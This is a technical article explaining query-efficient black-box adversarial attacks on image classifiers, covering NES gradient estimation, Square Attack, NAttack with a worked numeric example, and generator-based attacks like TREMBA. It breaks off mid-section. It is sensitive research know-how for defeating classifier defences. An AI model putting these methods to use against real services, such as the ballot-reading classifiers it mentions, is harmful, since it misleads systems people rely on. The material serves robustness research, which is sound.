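# Learned generative priors for query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks

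## Why does attacking a model through queries cost so much?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives the wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each possible label. The attacker adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to the pixels, and the top-scoring label changes from "cat" to "fish", although a person still sees a cat. Researchers described this weakness of neural networks in 2013.

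Anyone who has the network's weights can find such a perturbation quickly by computing the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel value. But most commercial classifiers run behind an online service, so an outsider can only send images and read the answers. An attack under that restriction is called a black-box attack. The classifier under attack is the target model, and a query is one image sent to it together with the answer it returns.

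Early black-box attacks used tens of thousands of queries or more on a single image. Since 2018, much of the research has focused on cutting that number by giving the attacker a prior, meaning knowledge before the first query of which perturbations are likely to work. Some priors are rules of thumb about images, such as that neighbouring pixels behave alike. Others are neural networks that the attacker trains in advance. How much either kind can reduce the number of queries depends on why the search needs so many without one, and the main reason is the number of pixels.

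### Goals and access

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual formal definition. Let $x$ be an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, $y$ its correct label, and $f_k(x)$ the score the classifier gives to label $k$. A second image $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the highest-scoring label of $\hat{x}$ differs from $y$, if $\hat{x}$ is still a valid image, and if

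$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ is the norm bound. With $p=\infty$, it limits the change to any single pixel value. A common setting on ImageNet, the standard photo collection for this research, is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. With $p=2$, $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

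This definition describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, is harder. Query counts are not comparable between the two kinds of attack, or between attackers with different access to the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, at the opposite extreme, the attacker builds an adversarial example against a surrogate model, a classifier under the attacker's own control, and hopes that the target model makes the same mistake. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly requires that the attacker send no queries to the target while generating the example. The attacker therefore can't correct the example if the surrogate behaves differently from the target.

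Query attacks lie in between, and they differ in what the target returns. Score-based attacks use the class probabilities, or the logits from which the network computes them, while label-only attacks use just the top label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how query counts and success rates change as the target returns less information. They ran targeted attacks at $\epsilon=0.05$ on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. With all the class probabilities, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, it rose to 2.7 million, and the success rate fell to 90%.

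Score-based and label-only attacks both need far fewer queries than they once did, but label-only attacks still need many more. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. The ranking of attacks also depends on the task. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eleven black-box attacks on classifiers that read election ballots and found that a score-based attack was the most effective overall, while transfer attacks generally failed. Most attacks with learned priors are score-based.

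Queries cost money as well as time. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of 2.40 US dollars per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so Ilyas and colleagues priced a million-query attack at 2,400 dollars. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) left most rival methods out of their test on Google's image service because some would have cost up to 150 dollars per image.

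### The margin loss

A score-based attacker needs one number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Most of these attacks use the margin loss:

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x').$$

For an untargeted attack, the loss is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The attack succeeds once this difference turns negative, because the classifier then no longer outputs the correct label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the same condition as the stopping rule in its general description of score-based attacks. For a targeted attack with chosen label $t$, the loss becomes $\max_{k\neq t} f_k(x') - f_t(x')$, the amount by which label $t$ trails the highest-scoring other label. Many papers use the logarithms of the probabilities and replace negative values of the loss with zero, so that the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the attack succeeds.

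The margin has a practical advantage over simpler losses in untargeted attacks. It always uses the wrong label that currently scores highest, so lowering it pushes the image towards the nearest decision boundary, beyond which the classifier picks another label. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) notes that cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers train on, lacks this guidance, and that a search using it tends to drift. Guo and colleagues lower the probability of the correct label instead of the margin.

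An attacker with white-box access lowers the loss by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the image slightly against the gradient, or against its sign when the norm bound applies to each pixel value separately, and then projects the result back inside the bound. The only information this requires from the model is the gradient $\nabla L$. A black-box attacker can therefore run the same procedure with an estimated gradient, and uses nearly all the queries to estimate it.

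### One pixel value at a time

The direct way to estimate a gradient is by finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value by a small amount $h$, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the perturbation that changes only value number $i$. This takes two queries per value. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has $64\times64\times3 = 12{,}288$ values, so one full gradient takes 24,576 queries, in line with the "more than 20,000" that Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, give for images of this size. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, put the cost of a single full gradient there at 536,406 evaluations. The one-sided variant, which reuses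 the loss of the unchanged image, halves the figure. An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps.

An attacker needs much less than the full gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran a one-step attack using the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates and random signs for the rest. At $\epsilon=0.05$, the attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. So a vector that points only roughly in the right direction is enough, and the problem becomes how to find one with few queries.

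### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient from whole-image changes instead of single pixel values. The attacker stops asking for the slope of $L$ at the image $x$ and works with the average loss over a cloud of nearby images. Let $\pi(x'\mid x)$ be the search distribution, the probability distribution from which the attack draws its candidates $x'$. The average loss is

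$$J(x)=\int L(x')\,\pi(x'\mid x)\,dx'.$$

Only $\pi$ depends on $x$ here, so the gradient passes under the integral and acts on $\pi$ alone:

$$\nabla_x J(x)=\int L(x')\,\nabla_x\pi(x'\mid x)\,dx'.$$

This is not yet an average that sampling could estimate, because $\nabla_x\pi$ is not a probability density. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi$ repairs that, since $\nabla\pi/\pi$ is the gradient of $\log\pi$:

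$$\nabla_x J(x)=\int L(x')\,\pi(x'\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(x'\mid x)\,dx' = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x')\,\nabla_x\log\pi(x'\mid x)\big].$$

The literature calls this step the log-likelihood trick. The last expression contains no derivative of $L$, only its values, and those are what queries return. The attacker chose $\pi$ and can differentiate it on paper. For Gaussian noise, $x'=x+\sigma\delta$ with every entry of $\delta$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\log\pi$ equals $-\|x'-x\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(x'-x)/\sigma^2=\delta/\sigma$. Replacing the expectation with a sample average gives

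$$\nabla_x J(x)\approx\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\sigma\delta_i)\,\delta_i .$$

In words: try random perturbations, weight each by the loss it produced, and add them up. Ilyas and colleagues brought this estimator to black-box attacks and added a refinement, antithetic sampling, which pairs every $\delta_i$ with its opposite $-\delta_i$:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma\delta_i)-L(x-\sigma\delta_i)}{2\sigma}\,\delta_i .$$

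This is a finite difference again, taken along $n$ random directions at two queries each. The name is slightly inaccurate because, as Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) point out in *AdvFlow*, true natural evolution strategies also rescale the gradient by the Fisher information matrix of the search distribution, and the attack literature omits this step. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still lists random-direction estimates, along with simple hill-climbing, as the common tools of score-based attacks.

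### What a hundred samples buy

Suppose the loss is linear near $x$, so that $L(x+\sigma\delta)=L(x)+\sigma\,g\cdot\delta$ with true gradient $g$. In each pair the constant cancels, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot\delta_i)\,\delta_i .$$

Split each $\delta_i$ into a part $a_i$ along the gradient and a remainder $r_i$ at right angles to it. In units of the gradient's length, direction $i$ contributes $a_i^2$ along the gradient and $a_ir_i$ sideways. The first averages to 1 however many directions the attacker tries. The second averages to zero but has an expected squared length of $d-1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $a_i^2$ itself fluctuates with variance 2. Averaging $n$ directions divides both kinds of noise by $n$. The estimate thus has an expected squared length of $1+(d+1)/n$, of which only the 1 is signal, and its cosine with the true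 gradient is about

$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. To first order, the cosine is also the ratio of the loss decrease from a fixed-length step along $\hat g$ to the decrease from a step of the same length along the true gradient.

| Search space | Dimensions | Cosine with 100 directions | Directions needed for cosine 0.40 |
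|---|---|---|---|
| A 512-number code | 512 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 64×64 colour image | 12,288 | 0.09 | about 2,400 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.026 | about 29,300 |
| 299×299 colour image | 268,203 | 0.019 | about 52,300 |

At the usual ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, then, a hundred random directions give a step about one fortieth as good as a white-box step. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong et al., 2019) proves a general theorem that implies nearly the same formula. Its directions all have length one, which changes the $d+1$ to $d-1$, a negligible difference at this size. A label-only attacker does a little worse, since each query reveals only which side of the boundary the image is on. *QEBA* (Li, Xu et al., 2020) puts the cosine in that case at around 0.02 for 100 queries at the same image size.

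A better statistical estimator alone will not save the attacker many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES gives nearly the same gradient estimate as least squares, which is optimal when the gradient could be any vector. Real gradients have structure, so a prior that captures it can reduce the number of queries needed.

### Fewer dimensions are not enough

The table might suggest an easy fix: pick 512 directions at random, search only among their combinations, and enjoy a cosine of 0.40. It does not work. The estimate would indeed have a cosine of 0.40 with the part of the gradient that lies inside the chosen subspace, but hardly any of the gradient lies there. If $A^2$ is the share of the squared gradient that a $k$-dimensional subspace keeps, the cosine with the full gradient is

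$$A\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+k+1}} .$$

A random subspace keeps on average a fraction $A^2=k/d$ of the gradient's squared norm. For 512 out of 150,528 dimensions that is 0.0034, so $A$ is 0.058. Multiplying by 0.40 gives a cosine of 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.026 available without a subspace. When $n$ is much smaller than $k$, the factor $\sqrt{k/d}$ lost in projection cancels the gain from $\sqrt{n/k}$, so the cosine is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ regardless of $k$. More queries do not help much either, because the cosine cannot exceed 0.058.

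A useful prior has to shrink the space while keeping much of the gradient. If those 512 dimensions held a quarter of the squared gradient instead of a third of one percent, a hundred directions would give a cosine of 0.20, nearly eight times the pixel-space figure. Li and colleagues report a subspace with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number, that keeps half the gradient's length, where a random subspace of that size would keep a quarter. They put the resulting cosine at around 0.06 (the formula above gives 0.05), two or three times the pixel-space figure.

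Shrinking the search space can exclude the best directions for a particular image. Guo and colleagues saw this when they restricted their attack to low-frequency patterns, which are smooth waves of light and dark across the image. When added or subtracted, 98% of these patterns lowered the probability of the correct label, compared with 73% of random directions in pixel space. The median number of queries for a targeted attack fell from 7,038 to 4,854, but the restricted search failed on about 2.5% of the images even after 60,000 queries, while the unrestricted search succeeded on all of them.

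The same arithmetic applies approximately to attacks that search a latent space, the space of codes that a generator network turns into images or perturbations. The reachable images form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, but the surface is nearly flat close to any one code, and the number of queries depends on how much of the gradient lies along it.

### The attacks that serve as yardsticks

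Six attacks without a specially trained prior are common baselines. ZOO, by Chen and colleagues, estimates the gradient by finite differences but updates the image after each small batch of pixel values, starting with the important ones. The NES attack, by Ilyas and colleagues, uses the random-direction estimate in projected gradient descent.

Bandits, the method that Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry built on their optimality result, adds two simple priors to random directions. Gradients at successive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the attack carries its estimate over from one step to the next. Neighbouring pixels also have similar gradients, so the attack estimates one value per square tile. Against Inception-v3, with a bound on the change to each pixel and a limit of 10,000 queries, the two priors cut the failure rate from 22.2% under NES to 4.6%, and reduced the average number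 of queries per successful attack from 1,735 to 1,117.

SimBA, from Guo and colleagues, does not use a gradient. It picks a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions and adds it to the image. If that does not help, it tries subtracting the direction instead, then moves on to another direction. Square Attack, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, starts from vertical stripes. It then recolours a randomly placed square, changing the pixels as much as the norm bound allows, and keeps the change if the margin loss falls.

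P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the attack of Cheng and colleagues, biases its random directions towards the gradient of a surrogate model and uses a formula to set the strength of the bias. The formula shows how little purely random sampling helps in high dimensions. With 50 directions on Inception-v3, it drops the random part once the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the true one reaches only about 0.02. On that model, under a Euclidean bound, P-RGF averaged 745 queries, compared with 1,718 for NES. Adding the tile prior reduced P-RGF's average to 649.

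Square Attack is the baseline that any learned prior has to beat to justify its training. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested which parts of the attack made it efficient on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Changing the same number of pixels at random places, with random signs, took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into a square reduced the average to 153, and also using one sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. No version failed on any image. These large gains came from two simple assumptions about images. Even the version without them used fewer queries than Bandits, which averaged 727 on the same network, so part of the advantage probably comes from always changing pixels by the full amount allowed. Square Attack was also the best score-based attack in the 2026 ballot tests. Averages of this kind count only successful attacks, so they can make a method that fails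 on hard images look more efficient than it is.

### Hand-made and learned priors

Tiles, squares, low frequencies and reused gradients are hand-made priors, regularities that a researcher noticed and wrote into the algorithm. They can be reused on a new target model without extra work. Bandits is a slightly mixed case, since its running estimate comes from the target model's responses. P-RGF is another, because it uses a classifier already trained for ordinary purposes and adds no training of its own.

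A learned prior comes from training done for the attack. Such priors differ in what the attacker learns, from what data, and whether the learning happens before or during the attack. Standard examples include AdvFlow, from Dolatabadi and colleagues, Meta Attack, from Du and colleagues, and NAttack, which Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *NATTACK* (2019). *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two more, CG-Attack and DifAttack, in a survey of work that combines priors with queries.

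| Attack | What it learns | From what data | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAttack | A search distribution for one image; optionally a network that predicts a good starting point | The target's answers; for the network, adversarial examples from earlier runs | During the attack; the network before |
| AdvFlow | What natural images look like, in a normalizing flow (an invertible network that turns noise into images) | Clean images | Before |
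| CG-Attack | A distribution of perturbations that depends on the image | Surrogate models, then the target's answers | Before, with part of it updated during |
| DifAttack | A code that separates adversarial features from visible content | Pairs of clean and adversarial images | Before |
| Meta Attack | A network that predicts the gradient for an image | Gradients of several known classifiers, then the target's answers | Before, with regular refitting during |

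The choice of training data mainly affects who can mount the attack. Clean images are easy to obtain, and Dolatabadi and colleagues report nearly the same performance when their flow trains on a similar dataset instead of the classifier's own. But a model of clean images contains no information about where classifiers go wrong, so there is no particular reason to expect its directions to capture much of the gradient. Gradients and adversarial examples from surrogate models do contain that information, provided the surrogate and the target share weaknesses, and using them can then reduce the number of queries. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that the surrogate-assisted score-based attacks, including P-RGF and CG-Attack, were more query-efficient.

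Learning before the attack uses no queries, but what the attacker learns may be wrong for this target, and a fixed prior can't be corrected during the attack. Learning during the attack fits the actual target but uses queries. CG-Attack and Meta Attack do some of both.

Andriushchenko and colleagues object that counting the queries saved by a surrogate leaves out the computation needed to train it, which is heavy at ImageNet scale. This matters less for an attacker who can download a suitable classifier or who plans to attack thousands of images, because the preparation per image is then small. But training a generator to save a few hundred queries makes little sense for someone who wants to change the label of a single picture.

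## What is gained by searching for a distribution of perturbations?

NAttack, by Li and colleagues, can run without advance training. For each image, it fits a probability distribution over small perturbations, using only the target model's outputs, until a random draw from the distribution is likely to fool the model. The only part an attacker can train in advance is an optional network that predicts a starting point for the search. In 2019 NAttack defeated most of the defences it was tested against, including several that had resisted the NES attack fairly well. Whether it also saves queries depends on the dataset and the goal of the attack.

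### From a point to a distribution

Where the NES attack updates a single image, NAttack updates the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian search distribution, so as to lower the average loss of the images that the distribution produces:

$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(\mathrm{proj}(g(z)))\big].$$

Here $f$ is the margin loss on log-probabilities, with negative values set to zero. To turn the random vector $z$ into an image, $g(z)=\tfrac12(\tanh z+1)$ first maps every entry to a valid pixel value between 0 and 1. Then $\mathrm{proj}$ clips the difference between $g(z)$ and the original image $x$ to the norm bound. Every sample is therefore an image the attacker could submit as a finished adversarial example.

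In the experiments of Li and colleagues, $z$ has 3,072 entries, one for each value of a 32 by 32 colour image, which is the image size in CIFAR-10, a dataset of photos in ten classes. For ImageNet, $g$ first enlarges $z$ by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing pixels by blending their neighbours. This interpolation is a hand-made smoothness prior that cuts the search from 268,203 dimensions to 3,072. With 300 samples, the cosine formula for random directions gives about 0.30 in the smaller space and 0.03 in the full one, but the 0.30 applies only to the part of the gradient that smooth patterns can express.

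As a final answer, a distribution is no better than a single perturbation. For any distribution $\pi$ on the set of allowed images,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}[f(x')]\;\ge\;\min_{x'}f(x'),$$

so the best distribution puts all its weight on the best perturbation. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, faced this problem when they trained classifiers against whole distributions of perturbations, and they added a reward for spread to prevent the collapse. NAttack avoids it by keeping $\sigma$ fixed, at a value chosen by grid search, and updating only $\mu$. The benefit of the distribution is in the search: averaging over a cloud of images gives a smooth function of $\mu$ even where the classifier's own output jumps.

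### One iteration in numbers

This example uses an "image" with two pixel values, $x=(0.50,\,0.80)$, and a norm bound of 0.03. The search starts from the mean that reproduces the image, $\mu=\operatorname{arctanh}(2x-1)=(0,\,0.693)$. We set $\sigma=0.1$, as in the paper, and draw four samples $z_i=\mu+\sigma\delta_i$. The losses below are invented.

| Sample | Noise $\delta_i$ | Change to the image | After clipping | Loss | Z-score |
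|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | (+0.050, +0.016) | (+0.030, +0.016) | 0.8 | −0.63 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.025, +0.030) | (−0.025, +0.030) | 1.4 | +1.26 |
| 3 | (0.4, −1.5) | (+0.020, −0.052) | (+0.020, −0.030) | 0.6 | −1.26 |
| 4 | (−1.2, −0.2) | (−0.060, −0.006) | (−0.030, −0.006) | 1.2 | +0.63 |

The attacker sends the four clipped images to the target model and computes the losses. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation 0.316. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives the z-scores $\hat f_i$, and the mean then moves by

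$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat f_i\,\delta_i .$$

The two entries of the sum are −2.53 and +2.72. With the paper's learning rate $\eta=0.008$ and $b=4$ samples, the factor in front of the sum is 0.02, so $\mu$ becomes (0.051, 0.639). In pixel values, the centre of the distribution is now (0.525, 0.782). The first value is brighter than before and the second is darker, as in sample 3, which had the lowest loss. The attacker has used four queries and repeats the procedure from the new mean until a sample fools the model.

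The attack converts the losses to z-scores, so the step does not depend on whether they differ by thousandths or by tens. Li and colleagues found that this lets the attack use one constant learning rate.

Half of the values in the table end up at the norm bound, which is typical. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a bound of 0.031, a mid-grey pixel value reaches the bound in a little over half of the draws, so NAttack tries near-maximal changes from its first query. The finished perturbations are even larger. In ImageNet tests with a bound of 0.05, *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) reports an average Euclidean length of 24.0 for NAttack and 17.7 for the NES attack, out of a possible 25.9. As with Square Attack, these near-maximal changes probably account for some of NAttack's strength.

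### Clipping before the query

The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues clips only after each gradient step, so near the bound some of the images it queries lie outside it, and the clip can undo part of the step estimated from those queries. NAttack clips each sample before the query, so every loss is measured on an image within the bound. If an entry of $\mu$ drifts far beyond the bound, nearly all samples take the same clipped value there and further drift has no effect.

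Li and colleagues describe NAttack as independent of the classifier's gradient. It still estimates a gradient, that of $J$ with respect to $\mu$, using the same log-likelihood trick as NES. It also samples much more widely. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran NES with a sampling width of 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1. NAttack's $\sigma$ of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.05 for a mid-grey pixel, fifty times as wide. Sampling this widely should average out small bumps in the loss that would mislead a local estimate.

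Li and colleagues turned the NES attack into NAttack one part at a time to see which differences matter, using two defended classifiers. THERM-ADV encodes each pixel value with a non-differentiable "thermometer" code and adds adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). SAP (stochastic activation pruning) randomly drops neurons.

| Version of the attack | Success on THERM-ADV | Success on SAP |
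|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| With clipping inside the objective | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| With the tanh change of variables as well | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| With z-scored losses as well | 90.9% | 100% |
| Full NAttack | 91.2% | 100% |

On THERM-ADV, the change of variables added 28.6 percentage points, more than twice the 12.4 points from moving the clip. This is a little surprising, since the paper emphasizes the order of projection so heavily. The ablation added the parts in only one order, so another order might divide the gain differently. It also doesn't separate the two effects of the tanh function, which keeps pixel values valid and scales the noise by brightness. The scaling occurs because the slope of $g$ at a pixel value $x$ is $2x(1-x)$, which is large for mid-grey and almost zero for black or white.

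### The optional starting point

The regression network is the only part of NAttack that carries anything over from one image to the next. To train it, Li and colleagues ran NAttack on training images and paired each image with the adversarial example it produced. Their network, which they adapted from one that labels the regions of a photograph, takes a clean image and predicts the offset

$$\operatorname{arctanh}(2x_{adv}-1)-\operatorname{arctanh}(2x-1),$$

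reduced to 32 by 32 pixels for ImageNet. This prediction sets the starting mean.

They tested the network on 100 ImageNet images against a classifier that randomly resizes and pads its inputs, with 40 samples per iteration. With the network, the success rate rose from 82% to 91.9%, and the average time per successful attack fell from 70.8 to 48.2 seconds. A white-box attack took 3.5 seconds. Both versions used the same number of samples per iteration, so queries probably fell by about a third too, although the paper gives only times. The comparison may understate the benefit, because both averages leave out failures and the version with the network failed less often.

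But the 48 seconds do not include the earlier runs that supplied the training pairs. If those runs query the target model, the attacker makes thousands of queries per pair before the first real attack.

### Thirteen defences

Li and colleagues attacked 13 published defences and two undefended classifiers, using the dataset and norm bound from each defence's original paper. For comparison they ran the NES attack and BPDA, a white-box method that substitutes approximations for gradients that a defence hides or distorts. NAttack succeeded on every image for six of the defences, and on more than 90% for another five. These are the most informative cases:

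| Target model | NES attack | White-box BPDA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Undefended Inception-v3, ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial training of a network with random weights | not run | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training against a perturbation generator | 53.7% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
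| Random resizing and padding | 45.9% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Denoising network | not run | 100% | 95.5% |
| Pixel deflection (random pixel swaps, then denoising) | 8.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

The black-box attack NAttack probably beat the white-box attack BPDA because BPDA was weak against those particular models. Access to the weights is not itself a disadvantage, since anyone who has them could also run NAttack. NAttack did not need to be tailored to each defence, so it is useful for checking whether a classifier is robust or merely has uninformative gradients.

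NAttack's 47.9% success rate against adversarial training is low, but close to what white-box attacks achieved. The classifier labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy under NAttack is about 45.5%. Dong and colleagues later combined several white-box attacks against a released adversarially trained model and reduced its accuracy from 87.25% to 44.89%. The remaining images seem to be hard for any attack of that period.

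All these success rates were obtained with a very large query budget. The default settings allow 600 iterations of 300 samples, or up to 180,000 queries per image, and Li and colleagues then retuned the learning rate and sample size for images on which the attack still failed. The rates therefore cannot be compared with those of attacks that stop at 10,000 queries.

The 2019 benchmark is stricter, because Dong and colleagues limited every score-based attack to 20,000 queries. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 48.6% accuracy under NAttack and 65.5% under NES, while a white-box attack with 20 gradient steps left it at 48.3%. So NAttack nearly matched the white-box result with a ninth of its default query budget. Its lead over NES was larger on random self-ensemble (RSE), a defence that injects noise into the network and averages the predictions. RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES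 and 48.6% under NAttack. Dong and colleagues think the random outputs make NES's gradient estimates useless. This fits NES's narrow sampling, because a tiny change to the image changes the loss by less than the noise does. Li and colleagues had reported 100% success on RSE with NAttack. The two tests used networks of different clean accuracy, but the contrast suggests that many of those successes took far more than 20,000 queries.

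### Little transfer between defended models

A distribution that fits one target could be a useful starting point for attacking another. Li and colleagues checked this indirectly by taking the adversarial examples for 1,000 images that had fooled one CIFAR-10 classifier and testing them on the others. Most examples that fooled one defended model failed on the rest. Examples transferred more easily from defended models to undefended ones than in the other direction, and those from the white-box attack transferred better than NAttack's.

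A shared architecture helped examples transfer somewhat. Those made for an undefended Wide ResNet worked better on SAP and plain thermometer encoding, but rarely worked on THERM-ADV, although all three defenses use that network. Examples made for adversarially trained models transferred well to other models, but few examples transferred to adversarially trained models. Preparing on an ordinary classifier will therefore probably help little in attacking an adversarially trained one.

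### Queries compared with NES

Li and colleagues also plotted the average number of queries against the success rate for six defended models. NAttack needed fewer queries than NES at most success rates, and the gap widened as the success rate rose. On SAP, NAttack needed fewer queries only above 80% success. SAP also slowed NAttack considerably compared with an undefended network, even though NAttack eventually reached 100% success against both.

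For undefended models, Bai and colleagues provide the more useful comparison because they gave both attacks the same, smaller number of samples per iteration (30 to 100, depending on the task). They also tested NP-Attack, their own variant of NAttack. The table lists average query counts, at success rates of 95% or higher. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Task | NES attack | NAttack | NP-Attack |
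|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2,549 | 4,357 | 1,226 |
| MNIST, targeted | 2,693 | 5,981 | 2,693 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 857 | 183 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 616 | 1,151 | 589 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 3,985 | 2,075 | 867 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 33,360 | 14,229 | 8,001 |

NAttack cut the query count by nearly four fifths on untargeted CIFAR-10 and by about half on ImageNet. The 183 queries on CIFAR-10 are fewer than a single iteration uses at the default sample size, so the default wastes queries on easy images. However, Bandits averaged only 1,165 queries on untargeted ImageNet, though it needed 25,341 on the targeted task, well above NAttack.

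On MNIST, NAttack was clearly worse than NES. The tanh function may well be the cause. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, where the slope of $g$ is close to zero, so the noise hardly changes those pixels. The perturbation lengths support this explanation, since NAttack's untargeted perturbations reached about 38% of the maximum length on MNIST, compared with 94% on CIFAR-10. The change of variables that helped NAttack most on THERM-ADV would then be a handicap on images with a black background.

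NES also performed best on targeted CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods find the direction of a target class more easily, but that doesn't explain why NAttack performed best on targeted ImageNet. It is also odd that the NES figure is lower than the one for the easier untargeted task, so I would put little weight on this row.

### The cost of independent pixels

NAttack's Gaussian adds independent noise of equal width to every entry of $z$, so changes to neighbouring pixels are correlated only through the interpolation used on ImageNet.

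NP-Attack keeps the same update loop but replaces this Gaussian noise on pixels with noise on the codes of a neural process, a network that learns to reconstruct an image pixel by pixel. Bai and colleagues trained it on clean images, which took 45 hours for CIFAR-10 and 72 hours for ImageNet on one graphics card. The better version of NP-Attack searches a much larger space than NAttack, with 128 numbers for every pixel value, yet it needed roughly half as many queries on CIFAR-10. A version that searched a single 128-number code for the whole image averaged 144 queries on the untargeted task, compared with 94 for the better version, so the benefit can't come from having fewer coordinates. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the trained decoder, which can reproduce adversarial images but not images with plain random noise, and so keeps many useless candidates from being sent to the target model.

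Independence seems to matter less for the attack's final strength. With full access to gradients, Dong and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained model using several kinds of distribution. Independent Gaussian noise passed through tanh left the model with 49.97% accuracy. A generator network that could make pixels depend on one another left 50.36%, and an ordinary 20-step gradient attack left 50.03%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one generator served all images while the Gaussian was fitted to each image separately. Still, a Gaussian with independent components can evidently produce perturbations about as strong as the alternatives do, though they are hard to find from queries alone.

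*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that black-box attacks become much more efficient when they search only a low-rank subspace, where a few patterns make up the whole perturbation. NAttack could in principle learn such patterns by fitting the correlations between entries of $z$ as well as their means. But 3,072 entries have about 4.7 million pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate from a few thousand queries on one image. The attacker therefore needs a source for these patterns other than the target model's outputs, such as clean images or a surrogate model.

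## How does a generator trained on a known model cut queries?

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute any number of adversarial examples on it without querying the target. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, used a surrogate in this way to train a generator network that outputs perturbations. Their attack, TREMBA (transferable embedding-based black-box attack), then searches the generator's latent space for a code whose perturbation fools the target. Its targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers averaged about 1,000 queries, while nearly every competing method needed more than 6,000. The latent space is about a hundred times smaller than pixel space, but its size seems to matter less than what the generator learned to produce.

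### Training against the surrogate

The generator has two halves. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the code into a perturbation:

$$\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)).$$

The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, and the attack never has to clip a perturbation back inside the norm bound.

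Let $F_s(\cdot)_k$ be the surrogate's logit for label $k$. For an untargeted attack, Huang and Zhang train both halves together to minimise

$$\max\Big(F_s(x+\delta)_y-\max_{j\neq y}F_s(x+\delta)_j,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

For a targeted attack with chosen label $t$, the first term becomes $\max_{j\neq t}F_s(x+\delta)_j-F_s(x+\delta)_t$. This is the margin loss again, with a floor of $-\kappa$ instead of zero.

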